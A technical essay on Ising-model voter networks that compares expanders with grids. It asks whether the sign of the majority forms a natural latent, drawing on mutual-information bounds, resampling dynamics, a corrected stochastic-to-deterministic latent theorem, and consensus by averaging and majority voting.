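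The dependence is weak in the random network with three contacts per voter. At β = 0.6, the correlation between two voters, given the sign, is multiplied by 0.43 for each conversation between them. In a population of a million, a typical pair is about 18 conversations apart, so a path of that length transmits a correlation of about three in ten million.

### Information across a boundary

Now divide the whole population into two large groups, S and T. Let S′ be the members of S who have a contact in T, and T′ the members of T who have a contact in S. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, proved that

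I(S; T) = I(S′; T′) ≤ |S′| bits.

The other members of S can affect T only through S′, so they add no information about T once we know the opinions in S′. Each member of S′ contributes at most one bit of information about T. Wolf and colleagues worked with lattices, but Lau and Grassberger's *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model* (2012) states the equality for any graph on which variables interact only with their neighbours.

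On the grid of a million voters, a straight line down the middle has 1,000 voters along each side, so the halves share at most 1,000 bits. An expander can't be split in half with so few voters on the boundary. *Almost Difference Sets in Nonabelian Groups* (2017) includes a lemma that the number of links between S and T is at least (d − λ₂)|S||T|/n. With ten contacts per voter and λ₂ = 6, two halves of a million voters have at least a million links between them, so at least 100,000 voters in each half have a contact in the other. The upper bound on the bits the halves share is then proportional to n.

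A large upper bound doesn't prove that the halves share much information. Codes built on expanders give exact examples where they do, but for the Ising model the general argument is heuristic. In the earlier network with three contacts per voter at β = 0.6, each voter supports A with probability 84 per cent given that A leads, so two unrelated voters agree 73 per cent of the time, while two contacts agree 85 per cent of the time. One voter's opinion therefore gives about 0.10 bits about a contact's opinion beyond what the sign gives.

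Every link between S and T has this excess agreement. Since each voter has only a few contacts, we can choose a fixed fraction of the links so that they are all far from one another. Distant links are nearly independent given the sign, by the same reasoning as for small regions. If their contributions add up, S and T share information proportional to the number of links between them, which is itself proportional to n.

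The weak point is the addition, because links that are nearly independent in pairs could still depend on each other collectively. Paliy and Sohn (2026) partly address this in *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models*. They proved that, if the interactions satisfy a condition on their strength and one party has a large enough majority, the covariance matrix of the opinions has a bounded largest eigenvalue. No weighted sum of opinions then fluctuates much more than it would among independent voters, so no weighted sum acts as a second collective variable. Their condition requires β to be below about 1/(8√d), whereas order needs β above about 1/d, so the result covers only networks in which each voter has well over 60 contacts.

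### An exact calculation

For one kind of division, the heuristic step is unnecessary. Suppose half of the voters live in towns and half in the country, and each has three randomly chosen contacts, all from the other half. This network is still an expander in the sense of edge expansion. Let S be the town voters and T the country voters. Given all the opinions in the country, the town voters are independent of each other, because no two of them talk. The shared information is

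I(S; T) = H(S, T) − H(S | T) − H(T | S).

The last two terms add up each voter's uncertainty given the opinions of three contacts. The first term, the total entropy, follows from the formula for log Z that Montanari and colleagues use. At β = 0.6, the total entropy per voter is 0.472 bits and the uncertainty given the contacts is 0.373 bits, so town and country share 0.099 bits per voter. The same calculation at other values of β gives the following totals for a million voters.

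| β | Support for the losing party | Bits shared by town and country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | about 162,000 |
| 0.6 | 16% | about 99,000 |
| 0.8 | 2% | about 17,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.4% | about 3,500 |

The sign accounts for one bit of the shared information in each row. Stronger conformity reduces the rest, because when almost everyone agrees, little variation is left to correlate. At β = 2.5, a population of a million has fewer than one dissenter on average, and town and country share only about 0.04 bits beyond the sign. The sign is then a good natural latent even for halves. But the shared information still grows with the population, and at the same β the two halves of a population of a billion would share about 40 bits beyond the sign.

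The split between town and country is extreme because it cuts every link. But in a typical random network with three contacts per voter, even the split into halves that cuts the fewest links cuts between 91,000 and 167,000. At 0.10 bits per link, the halves would still share roughly 10,000 to 17,000 bits at β = 0.6.

Simulations on grids support the idea that shared information is proportional to the boundary. Białas, Korcyl and Stebel (2023), in *Mutual information of spin systems from autoregressive neural networks*, trained neural networks to reproduce the Ising probabilities and used them to estimate the information shared by two parts of a square grid. Their largest grids were 66 voters wide, or 130 for weak conformity. Except near the threshold, where the finite size of the grids distorted the results, the estimates fitted the formula

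I = α × (length of the boundary) + r.

The constant r was zero below the threshold and one bit above it. That bit is the sign, and the boundary term is what remains once the sign is accounted for. Three divisions into blocks gave the same α. In a fourth division, the two parts were the black and white squares of a chessboard, so every voter was on the boundary, and the shared information grew with the area of the grid.

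Grids can therefore have bad divisions too, but they also have good ones. Lau and Grassberger estimated that the information shared by the two halves of a long, wide cylinder peaks at about 0.134 bits per voter along the cut, near β = 0.417. The halves of a cylinder 1,000 voters around would then share at most about 134 bits, roughly a hundredth of the estimate for the best division of the expander. Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, had already found that the peak lies below the threshold for order, and that the total shared information approaches one bit, the sign, as conformity becomes very strong.

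The uniqueness theorem is useless for halves of an expander because its bound includes the mediation error, which is large there. A bound of 10,000 bits does not constrain a variable that has only one bit.

A larger latent consisting of every town voter's opinion would account for the leftover dependence, since it mediates exactly between town and country, but it isn't redundant. Someone who knows every opinion in the country still has 0.37 bits of uncertainty about each town voter's opinion at β = 0.6, or about 186,000 bits in total. Each side's opinions provide a lot of noisy evidence about individual opinions on the other side, but a natural latent would need facts that can be determined from either side alone.

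### Why a buffer zone does not help

In the gas example, Wentworth and Lorell expect independence only between chunks that are not too close together. On a grid, leaving out the small share of voters near the boundary between two chunks provides enough distance. If opposite edges of the million-voter grid are joined to form a torus, two strips 10 voters wide split it into halves. The strips contain 20,000 voters, or 2 per cent of the population.

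Gheissari and Sinclair (2021), in *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations*, proved a form of decay with distance that makes such buffers effective. They compared a voter's probabilities when party A leads with those when everyone more than r steps away supports A. On the torus, the difference falls exponentially with r at every β above the threshold. At β = 0.6, the exact solution of the grid model implies that correlations given the sign fall by about 69 per cent per step, so only a few millionths remain across a strip of width 10.

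Gheissari and Sinclair also proved decay of this kind on random regular graphs, though only for sufficiently large β. The problem on an expander is finding two large groups with any distance between them. Suppose that S and T are more than r hops apart, so that no walk of r steps leads from one to the other. Treat every r-step walk as a link in a new network. Each voter then has dʳ links, and every eigenvalue except the top one is at most λʳ in absolute value. The expander mixing lemma applies to this network too, and the number of links between S and T is zero, so

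dʳ|S||T|/n ≤ λʳ√(|S||T|), which gives √(|S||T|) ≤ (λ/d)ʳ n.

The best expanders, called Ramanujan graphs, have λ of at most 2√(d − 1), which is 6 when d = 10. Two equal groups more than 10 hops apart can then each contain at most 0.6¹⁰ of the voters, or about 0.6 per cent. The buffer would have to contain everyone else, nearly 99 per cent of the voters. A random network of a million voters with ten contacts each would not have even groups this small, because the longest distance between any two voters is only about eight hops.

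For narrow buffers the inequality is weak. When r = 1, it allows each group to hold up to 60 per cent of the population. Haemers proved a sharper version for two groups with no links between them, quoted in *On Spielman's Laplacian Eigenratio Conjecture and Related Problems* (2026). For an expander with d = 10 and λ = 6, it implies that

|S||T| / ((n − |S|)(n − |T|)) ≤ (λ/d)² = 0.36.

Two equal groups with no links between them can therefore each hold at most 37.5 per cent of the voters. Applying the same inequality to r-step walks replaces λ/d with its r-th power and gives the following bounds for separating two equal groups.

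| Distance between the groups | Voters left out on the torus | Voters left out on the expander |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hop | 0.2% | at least 25% |
| More than 2 hops | 0.4% | at least 47% |
| More than 3 hops | 0.6% | at least 64% |
| More than 10 hops | 2% | at least 98.8% |

The same spectral gap that keeps blocs from holding out against the national majority also prevents a modeller from isolating them from each other.

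### How large should the parts be?

Wentworth and Lorell's advice to group many observations into a few large chunks works for rolls of a die, where grouping improves redundancy and leaves mediation exact. On an expander, grouping makes mediation worse. In a network of n voters with d contacts each, two randomly chosen groups of s voters have about ds²/n links between them, so the information they share grows with the square of their size. For a million voters with three contacts each at β = 0.6, each direct link contributes about 0.10 bits. Indirect routes through other voters add roughly 60 per cent to the contribution from direct links, because every extra step doubles the number of routes but multiplies the squared correlation by 0.19.

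With 30 voters in each group, the groups share about 0.0004 bits on average beyond the sign, and either group leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the sign, so the sign is an excellent natural latent at this size. With 1,000 voters per group, redundancy is even better, but the groups share about half a bit beyond the sign. With 20,000, they share about 200 bits. The shared information passes one bit at around 1,400 voters per group, and this threshold grows like √n. Compact neighbourhoods of size s have fewer links between them than scattered groups of that size, but the number of links still grows like s²/n.

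Small groups also have to be samples from the population. If they cover all of it, we can merge them into two halves, and the mediation error for the whole collection is at least the information those halves share. So cutting a country into 30,000 small districts doesn't make the sign mediate between all of them at once.

Expansion strengthens redundancy but weakens mediation, and which effect matters more depends on the size of the observed parts. A pollster comparing two small samples gets a natural latent from an expander if conformity is strong enough, including at values of β where the grid has no dominant party. A modeller observing two halves of the population does better on the grid, where a thin buffer makes the halves nearly independent given the sign.

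## What repeated resampling keeps and what it erases

Whether the sign of the majority is a natural latent on an expander depends on which groups of voters a modeller compares. Wentworth has also proposed a definition of redundant information that doesn't need such groups. The modeller repeatedly picks a voter at random, erases that voter's opinion, and redraws it from its probabilities given everyone else's opinions. Redundant information is whatever the opinions still reveal about the original ones after a very large number of redraws.

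A fact survives repeated resampling if it has copies elsewhere. In one of Wentworth's examples, we erase one human genome from a large collection and redraw it given the others. Where all the others agree, the new genome matches them. Where a tenth of them carry a mutation, the new one has about a 10 per cent chance of carrying it. Repeating this preserves what human genomes have in common and loses what was particular to each person.

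His simplest example has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable given the other restores its original value, so the result of the flip is never lost. But if the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each redraw copies the other variable with a 10 per cent chance of error, and the errors accumulate. After ten redraws the latest value agrees with the original record only about 55 per cent of the time, and after a hundred the agreement is no better than chance.

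Redrawing one voter's opinion is certain to preserve a fact only if everyone else's opinions already determine it. So the facts that last forever are those we can still work out after dropping any one voter, which is the exact form of weak redundancy. Strong redundancy is stricter, so surviving the redraws doesn't show that a single district reveals the fact.

### Many variables or many redraws

Wentworth points out that statisticians use this resampling process, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from complicated distributions. In the Ising model, the process is called Glauber dynamics, and "chain mixing" refers to the mixing of this process.

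In a finite Ising model, no information survives resampling forever, because each resampled spin can take either value and so any configuration can eventually turn into any other. Wentworth therefore lets both the number of variables and the number of resampling steps go to infinity, and whether information survives then depends on which limit is taken first.

He illustrates this with a stick of unknown length that we measure N times, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. In each round we redraw the length given the measurements, then redraw every measurement given the new length. The redrawn length differs from the average measurement by about σ/√N, and the new average differs from the redrawn length by about as much. The average therefore drifts by about σ√(2/N) in one round and, because the steps are random, by about σ√(2T/N) in T rounds. With 10,000 measurements and σ = 1 mm,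 the drift is about 0.14 mm after 100 rounds and 14 mm after a million. The original length is preserved through any fixed number of rounds if N goes to infinity first, but lost if T does.

Wentworth leaves this problem to mathematicians and, for practical purposes, counts a quantity as conserved if it lasts a long time when N is large. A commenter on his proposal also objected that if the number of variables is infinite from the start, the surviving information may often be infinite too, in which case no compact summary could contain it.

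Voters who ignore each other show how this can happen. Suppose each voter reconsiders once a day on average, at random times, so a day contains about n redraws. The probability that a given voter hasn't reconsidered after t days is e^(−t). In a population of a million, today's opinions carry about 13,000 bits of information about the opinions of two days ago, 33 bits about those of five days ago and 0.6 bits about those of a week ago. With infinitely many voters, this information is infinite after any finite number of days, even though these voters have nothing in common for a summary to capture.

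### How much redundancy fast mixing allows

A chain that mixes quickly soon loses information about the original opinions, so it has no redundant information in Wentworth's sense. A short calculation shows what this implies for a natural latent's strong redundancy when we allow a small error.

Suppose that two separate districts each give an estimate of which party leads, that either answer is equally likely, and that the two estimates disagree with probability δ at equilibrium. Start at equilibrium and make T redraws, where T is the usual mixing time. This means that after T redraws from any start, the probability of any event is within one quarter of its equilibrium value. The first district's estimate must then have changed with a probability of at least one quarter. But each redraw alters only one voter, so the two estimates can't change at the same moment. If the first estimate has changed,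 the two must have disagreed at some point, and the probability of that is at most (T + 1)δ. Therefore

δ ≥ 1/(4(T + 1)).

If a million voters mix in about 14 million redraws, or two weeks, the two districts must disagree in at least about 1 in 55 million cases. Fast mixing therefore rules out near-perfect redundancy but allows an error rate of 1 per cent. For example, a coin and a record of it that is right 99 per cent of the time each give a good estimate of the other, yet a few hundred redraws erase the original value. An error rate that is exponentially small in n requires an exponentially long mixing time.

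### Glauber dynamics on random regular graphs

For random networks in which every voter has d contacts, the mixing time changes abruptly at β_c = artanh(1/(d − 1)), the same threshold at which the sign becomes redundant. Below it, the chain mixes in O(log n) days from any start, a result that Paliy and Sohn credit to Mossel and Sly. No chain of this kind could be much faster, because nearly everyone must reconsider at least once, which takes about ln n days, or 14 days for a million voters. Above the threshold, mixing takes exp(Θ(n)) days, so the time grows exponentially with n. This is because the population must pass through a near tie to get from a lead for A to a lead for B, and near ties are exponentially unlikely.

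Although a random walk on the graph mixes rapidly on both sides of the threshold, the resampling chain does so only below it, where there is no redundant sign to find.

Although full mixing takes exponentially long, everything except the sign disappears within a constant times log n days if conformity is strong enough and the initial opinions lean far enough to one side. *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (Li and Sly, 2026) proves this for a random d-regular graph with d ≥ 7 and β = C/d, where C is larger than some constant C₀. For some ε between 0 and 1 and L > 0, which depend only on C and d, the following holds with probability tending to one as n grows. From any initial opinions with an average spin of at least ε, the distribution of opinions after t days is within n^(−10) of equilibrium conditional on A leading, for all t from L log n to exp(n/L).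 The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The same holds for B if the initial average is at most −ε.

The outcome depends on how many voters support A at the start, not on which ones. If ε is 0.2, for example, A needs 60 per cent of the vote. The required lead shrinks to zero as C and d grow. The constant C₀ is unspecified, so the theorem applies only from some multiple of the threshold upwards.

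The proof compares two copies of the process, one begun from the given start and one from an equilibrium state in which A leads. Both copies use the same timetable and the same random numbers, so a voter whose contacts hold the same opinions in both copies makes the same choice in both. Each disagreement between the copies lasts about a day, until the voter reconsiders. Before then it can spread to the voter's contacts, but most of them are surrounded by A supporters, so one changed opinion hardly affects them. Li and Sly estimate heuristically that a disagreement causes at most 4Ce^(−0.96C) new ones per day, which is about 0.16 at C = 5. The number of disagreements then falls exponentially and reaches zero after a time proportional to log n. Most of the proof deals with exceptions, such as voters whose contacts don't lean clearly towards A.

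An earlier paper, *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (Gheissari, Sly and Sohn, 2025), established the same kind of window for β above a constant multiple of (log d)/d. Its method tracks clusters of B supporters across the network and over time, and shows that the influence of the initial B supporters stays inside these clusters until the clusters die out. When β is below that level, the B supporters in a typical population led by A form one giant cluster, and the method no longer works. When the method works and d is large, the time needed is close to ln n, so a million voters would settle in about two weeks.

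Gheissari and colleagues expect the result to hold for any d ≥ 3, which would cover the earlier examples with three contacts per voter. Very small initial leads are a more serious difficulty. Some networks can be split so that nearly every voter has most of their contacts on their own side. If the two sides hold opposite opinions and conformity is extremely strong, hardly anyone switches, and the population can stay divided for a long time even though one side is slightly ahead.

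The theorem also covers the Potts model, where voters choose among q parties. If one party starts far enough ahead of every other, the population quickly reaches the equilibrium in which that party leads. When the q parties are interchangeable, the conserved fact is the leading party's identity, which carries log₂ q bits, or three bits for eight parties.

Paliy and Sohn reached the 1/d scale at the same time as Li and Sly, by a different method. Their theorem requires d to be large and β to lie between c₀/d and 1/(16√d) for some constant c₀, but it gives an explicit starting condition: an average spin of at least 2β. At β = 0.001, that means at least 50.1 per cent of the vote for A. They first study a modified chain that cancels any redraw that would take A's lead below a set level, and prove that it mixes quickly. They then show that the real chain drifts away from that level strongly enough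 to avoid it for an exponentially long time.

Two further results that Li and Sly cite suggest that the national balance is the main obstacle to mixing. In Kawasaki dynamics, contacts with opposite opinions swap them, so the total never changes. This chain mixes quickly at every total for β up to about 1/(8√d). The second result is for the Glauber chain, over a similar range of β. If a fair coin flip sets each voter's starting opinion, neither party has a built-in lead, and the chain approaches the full equilibrium in less than exponential time. In that equilibrium, each party is equally likely to lead.

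### The same question on a grid

The chain also mixes slowly on the grid above its threshold, so slow mixing alone doesn't favour expanders. Gheissari and Sly (2026), in *Rapid phase ordering of Ising dynamics on ℤ²*, studied an n × n torus of voters. Each voter initially supports A with probability p, independently of the others. They proved that, for some p₀ < 1, whenever p > p₀ and β is above the threshold, the population is close to the equilibrium led by A from time n^(o(1)) until e^(Ω(n)). The first expression grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and the second grows exponentially in n. They expect the theorem to hold for every p above one half, but this is unproven even when voters always follow the local majority.

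| Result | Network | Conformity | Start | Window in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheissari and colleagues | Random regular, d ≥ 7 | β above order (log d)/d | Any with a large enough lead | C log n to e^(n/C) |
| Li and Sly | Random regular, d ≥ 7 | β = C/d, C > C₀ | Any with average spin ≥ ε | L log n to e^(n/L) |
| Paliy and Sohn | Random regular, large d | c₀/d ≤ β ≤ 1/(16√d) | Any with average spin ≥ 2β | C log n to order e^(n/C) |
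| Gheissari and Sly | Torus of n × n voters | Any β above the threshold | Random, with p > p₀ | n^(o(1)) to e^(Ω(n)) |

The length of the window differs between the two networks. With a million voters, the exponent in that length is proportional to 1,000,000 on the random network but only to 1,000 on the torus, because a change of leader requires domain walls, which are much less likely to form on the random network. The sign lasts a very long time on both networks, so the difference matters little in practice unless the population is small or conformity is close to the threshold.

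The other difference helps the counter-argument more. On the random network, any start with a large enough lead for A is sufficient, but the torus has exceptions however large the lead is. Arrangements with long boundaries between the parties, such as a band of B supporters running all the way round the torus, can persist for a long time. The band's location is then a second fact that many redraws preserve, at least for a while. Such arrangements are exceedingly rare at equilibrium, so this advantage of expanders applies to populations that have not yet settled.

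### A period in which only the sign survives

These theorems suggest an answer to the order-of-limits problem for the Ising model. Suppose the population starts at equilibrium, and C and d are large enough for the usual equilibrium lead to exceed ε. If the number of voters and the number of days then grow together, the outcome depends on how fast the number of days grows.

| Days elapsed as n grows | What current opinions reveal about the original ones |
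|---|---|
| A fixed number | An unlimited number of bits, including traces of individual opinions |
| Between L log n and exp(n/L) | One bit, which party led |
| Far more than exp(Θ(n)) | Nothing |

The commenter's infinite information is in the first row, and the total loss of information in a finite system is in the last. Between them is an enormous range of times over which the answer stays the same. Even if L were 1,000, the range for a million voters would end only after about 10⁴³⁴ days. The stick has no such range. Its average measurement drifts continuously, and each doubling of the number of rounds erases about half a bit of information about the original length.

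This also matches an example in *Natural Latents* that Wentworth and Lorell call timescale separation. In their example, a Markov chain runs for T steps, and one component of its state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly scrambled. The conserved component should then be an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state at step T. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof or a specific chain.

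On random regular graphs, Li and Sly's theorem gives both redundancy and mediation. The sign is redundant because the original opinions determine it exactly, and the opinions at any time in the window determine it with an error probability of about n^(−10), or 10⁻⁶⁰ for a million voters. It mediates because, given the sign, the later opinions have nearly the same distribution whatever the original ones were, apart from a negligible set of unusual starts. The link between the two papers is an inference that appears in neither, but the step from the theorem to the two conditions is short.

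The parts here are the whole population at two different times, rather than two districts at the same time. Two halves of an expander can still share thousands of bits beyond the sign at every moment in the window. Those bits are not redundant, and resampling replaces them with new ones within about log n days. Resampling is therefore a good test of which shared information is redundant, but it doesn't make the halves independent.

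Wentworth hoped for a stronger result and sketched a proof that distant Markov blankets carry no information about each other once we know everything that resampling conserves. Like the Telephone Theorem, the argument requires an infinite sequence of nested blankets, so it gives no reason to expect the conserved quantities to mediate between large regions of an expander.

### Redrawing a noisy latent once

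The sign is a function of the opinions, but other latents contain noise. If Λ consists of the sign and an unrelated die roll, it still accounts for everything the districts share. But the die roll can't be determined from any one district, so Λ fails the redundancy condition H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε.

A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, allows for such noise. Over two parts, it requires mediation and small values of I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), which means that once we know one part, the other adds almost no information about Λ. The sign with the die roll passes this test. Latents that satisfy the entropy condition are called deterministic, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they are approximately unique, which stochastic ones are not.

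Stochastic latents are easier to look for than deterministic ones. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, we can search a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The post presented a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most a constant factor larger. Wentworth and Lorell then built their paper on deterministic latents, believing that they lost little generality by doing so.

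The proof relied on a claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* about redrawing the latent once. Suppose we draw a new latent Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. By construction, X₁ then gives no further information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The claim was that X₂ also gives little further information about Λ′ once X₁ is known. If both original errors were at most ε, the new one, I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁), would be at most 9ε.

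The argument had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with an uninformative constant most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it should be enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, approximate the KL divergence by a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which is an ordinary geometric distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Get from the old distribution to the new one in three short moves. The total distance is at most three times the longest move, and squaring it gives the factor of nine.

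Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the second step fails. The approximation requires the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities to approach one. Shrinking the errors in the way described makes both probabilities small but leaves their ratio unchanged, so an outcome that is four times as likely under one distribution as under the other remains four times as likely.

They also had a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Later examples make this ratio arbitrarily large, so the claim fails for any constant factor. The original proof of the August 2025 theorem depended on the claim, so it failed too. The main theorems of *Natural Latents* are unaffected because they assume the entropy condition and don't require converting a stochastic latent into a deterministic one.

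A weaker result did hold. Let P be the original distribution, and let Q and S be the distributions that result from redrawing Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Let R be the result of drawing a fresh X₁ from X₂, drawing Λ from that, and keeping the original parts. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S),

where D is the KL divergence. Imposing the two conditions one after the other therefore moves P by no more than the sum of the two separate errors. This limits how far R is from P, but it doesn't bound the redundancy error of the redrawn latent.

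In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof of the theorem, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It shows that there is a universal constant K such that, for any two variables X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the two variables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ K [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)].

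A good stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one with a total error at most K times as large. The proof gave K = 1771. Contributors in the comments lowered this to 698 and then to 96, and another contributor showed that K must be at least 1.948. Numerical searches suggest that the true value is close to 2. With K = 96, a stochastic latent needs a total error of about 0.001 bits to guarantee a deterministic one with a total error below 0.1 bits. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to construct Γ.

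The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but a stricter version that holds the mediation error fixed is false. In one counterexample, X₁ is a fair coin flip, X₂ is a copy of X₁ that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and Λ reveals X₁ with a probability of 1 per cent and is otherwise blank. The redundancy errors of Λ total about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has redundancy errors that total at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability that Λ reveals X₁ approaches zero.

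Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of parts, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a bound that depends on the number of parts. The claim about a single redraw remains false despite these results. The sign of the majority does not require them because it is already a function of the opinions.

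## Averaging and voting: how fast networks reach a readable consensus

Under Glauber dynamics, opinions never stop changing, and the time they take to reach equilibrium depends on conformity as well as on the network. Under some simpler rules, opinions spread through the network the way a random walker moves, so the spectral gap directly determines how fast they spread. These rules are the most favorable case for the counter-argument because graph mixing itself produces the agreement.

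### Repeated averaging

Suppose each voter starts with a number, +1 for party A and −1 for party B. In each round, every voter replaces their number with the average of their own number and their contacts' numbers. If everyone has d contacts, the total stays the same, so all the numbers move towards the starting average x̄.

To see how fast, we can expand the deviations from x̄ in the eigenvectors of the averaging matrix. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is constant across voters, and it drops out because the deviations sum to zero. Each round multiplies every other component by an eigenvalue of absolute value at most σ, the second-largest. Therefore

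‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ σᵗ ‖x(0) − x̄‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The starting norm is at most √n, and no single voter's error can exceed the norm. Every voter is therefore within δ of the average after

t = ln(√n/δ) / ln(1/σ)

rounds. *Decentralized Collaborative Learning with Probabilistic Data Protection* (2022) uses the same measure of convergence, √n σᵗ, for networks of cooperating computers.

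Voters include their own number because otherwise, on the torus and the cycle, opinions that alternate like the squares of a chessboard could switch in every round without reaching consensus. Including it, known as "lazy" averaging, slows convergence by a factor of at most about two, according to *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control*.

With d contacts, σ is (1 + λ₂)/(d + 1) on all three networks below. Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024) proved in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs* that large random regular networks have λ₂ extremely close to 2√(d − 1), which is 2.83 when d = 3.

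| A million voters | σ | Rounds to within 0.01 | Rounds to within 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, three contacts | 0.957 | 263 | 457 |
| Torus, 1,000 by 1,000 | 1 − 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Cycle | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 875 billion | 1.5 trillion |

An error of 0.01 is small enough to identify the leader if the leader has more than 50.5 per cent of the vote. In the closest possible race, A leads by two votes and the average is 0.000002. Determining its sign takes less than twice as many rounds, but voters must keep their numbers accurate to about six decimal places throughout.

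These counts are for the worst arrangement of opinions, such as one half of the torus supporting A and the other half B. If opinions are scattered at random, a typical voter on the torus is within 0.01 of the average after only about 2,000 rounds. The counts also assume a very simple rule, and *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization* (2014) describes a faster scheme whose time grows only in proportion to n on any connected network. No scheme can take fewer rounds than the longest distance between two voters, which is 500,000 steps on the cycle. *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) notes that voters could also add up their numbers along a branching tree of links and send the result back, using a number of messages proportional to n. Expansion therefore matters most when voters have no such plan to follow.

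Voters can recover the exact starting vote count from the consensus. If fair coin flips decide the opinions, this count carries about 11 bits, and every voter can work it out after 457 rounds. In the Ising model at equilibrium, even a district of 20,000 voters provides far fewer bits. However, the voters' numbers never become exactly equal, and if no eigenvalue of the averaging matrix is zero, their later decimal places still encode all the starting opinions. The average therefore becomes a good natural latent only once voters round their numbers.

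### Following the majority

In majority dynamics, voters hold opinions instead of numbers, and in every round each voter adopts the majority opinion among their contacts. *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz, 2012) proves that on a good enough expander, if one opinion starts with a large enough lead, all voters eventually adopt it.

Suppose that everyone has an odd number d of contacts and that A leads by αn votes. Let B′ be the set of voters who will support B in the next round. Each of them has more contacts among B's current supporters than among A's. But by the expander mixing lemma, the links from B′ to the two camps are roughly in proportion to the camps' sizes, and A's camp is larger. Both can be true only if B′ is small:

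|B′| ≤ 2(λ/(αd))² n.

If α is at least 4λ/d, B has at most an eighth of the vote after one round. If λ/d is also at most 3/16, A's new lead is large enough for the same argument to apply in every later round, so B's share stays at or below an eighth. Majority dynamics always settles into a fixed pattern or alternates between two patterns. Any voters not permanently on A's side would form a small group, and the mixing lemma implies that at least one of them has most of their contacts outside it. That voter would have joined A permanently, so the group must be empty.

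The conditions are hard to meet. A random network satisfies λ/d ≤ 3/16 only if everyone has at least 113 contacts, and with 113 contacts, A needs about 87 per cent of the initial vote. With 1,001 contacts, 63 per cent is enough.

*Opinion Forming in Erdős–Rényi Random Graph and Expanders* (Zehmakan, 2018) requires the same lead but only needs λ/d to be below 1/4, which random networks satisfy when each voter has at least 63 contacts. It also shows that once B has at most a quarter of the vote, each round multiplies B's support by at most 16(λ/d)². With 1,001 contacts per voter, this factor is 0.064, and the two results together imply that a million voters become unanimous within six rounds, however the initial opinions are arranged.

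Neither theorem covers networks in which each voter has three contacts, and unanimity can easily fail there. If a closed loop of voters all support B, each has two B supporters among their three contacts, so none ever switches. Random networks contain many loops of a few dozen voters. A few such loops hardly affect the overall result in a large district, so the leader can remain readable without unanimity.

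On a cycle, disagreement is widespread and permanent. Mossel and colleagues let each voter count their own opinion along with those of their two neighbours, so any two adjacent voters who agree keep their opinion forever. If each voter starts out supporting A with probability 60 per cent, A's share rises to only about 66 per cent before opinions stop changing.

When majority dynamics reaches unanimity from a large enough lead, the consensus shows which opinion led at the start but not by how much. The leader is harder to identify in a close race, and Zehmakan cites a proof by Land and Belew that no local updating rule identifies it from every start, even on a cycle. Averaging avoids this limit because voters can store numbers.

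In very dense networks, voters may become unanimous even if coin flips decide their initial opinions. According to *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (2014), if each pair of n voters is linked with probability p, one party has a constant chance of soon leading by a share of order √p. Unanimity requires a lead of clearly more than about 1/√(pn), so this lead is enough if voters have well over √n contacts each (√n is 1,000 in a population of a million).

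### Sampling a few contacts

Voters can also poll just a few contacts. In best-of-three voting, everyone asks three randomly chosen contacts in each round and adopts the majority opinion among them. If everyone knows everyone and a share x of the population supports A, the expected share in the next round is

H(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

Near an even split the slope of H is 1.5, so a small lead grows by about half in each round. Shimizu and Shiraga (2020), in *Quasi-majority Functional Voting on Expander Graphs*, studied all rules with a similar shape. A quasi-majority rule is smooth, shrinks minorities on average, and has a slope above 1 at an even split and below 1 near unanimity. A voter whose contacts are evenly divided must also have some chance of switching and some chance of keeping its opinion.

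They proved that if λ/d is at most of order n^(−1/4) and voters have similar numbers of contacts, any such rule reaches consensus in O(log n) rounds from every start, with probability tending to one. A random regular network meets this condition only if everyone has at least on the order of √n contacts, which excludes the sparse networks in the earlier sections. If λ/d is only below some constant, O(log n) rounds are still enough, but only from a lead of order (λ/d)² or √(log n / n), whichever is larger. On a random network with d contacts, (λ/d)² is about 4/d, so best-of-three voting can work from smaller leads than majority dynamics when d is large.

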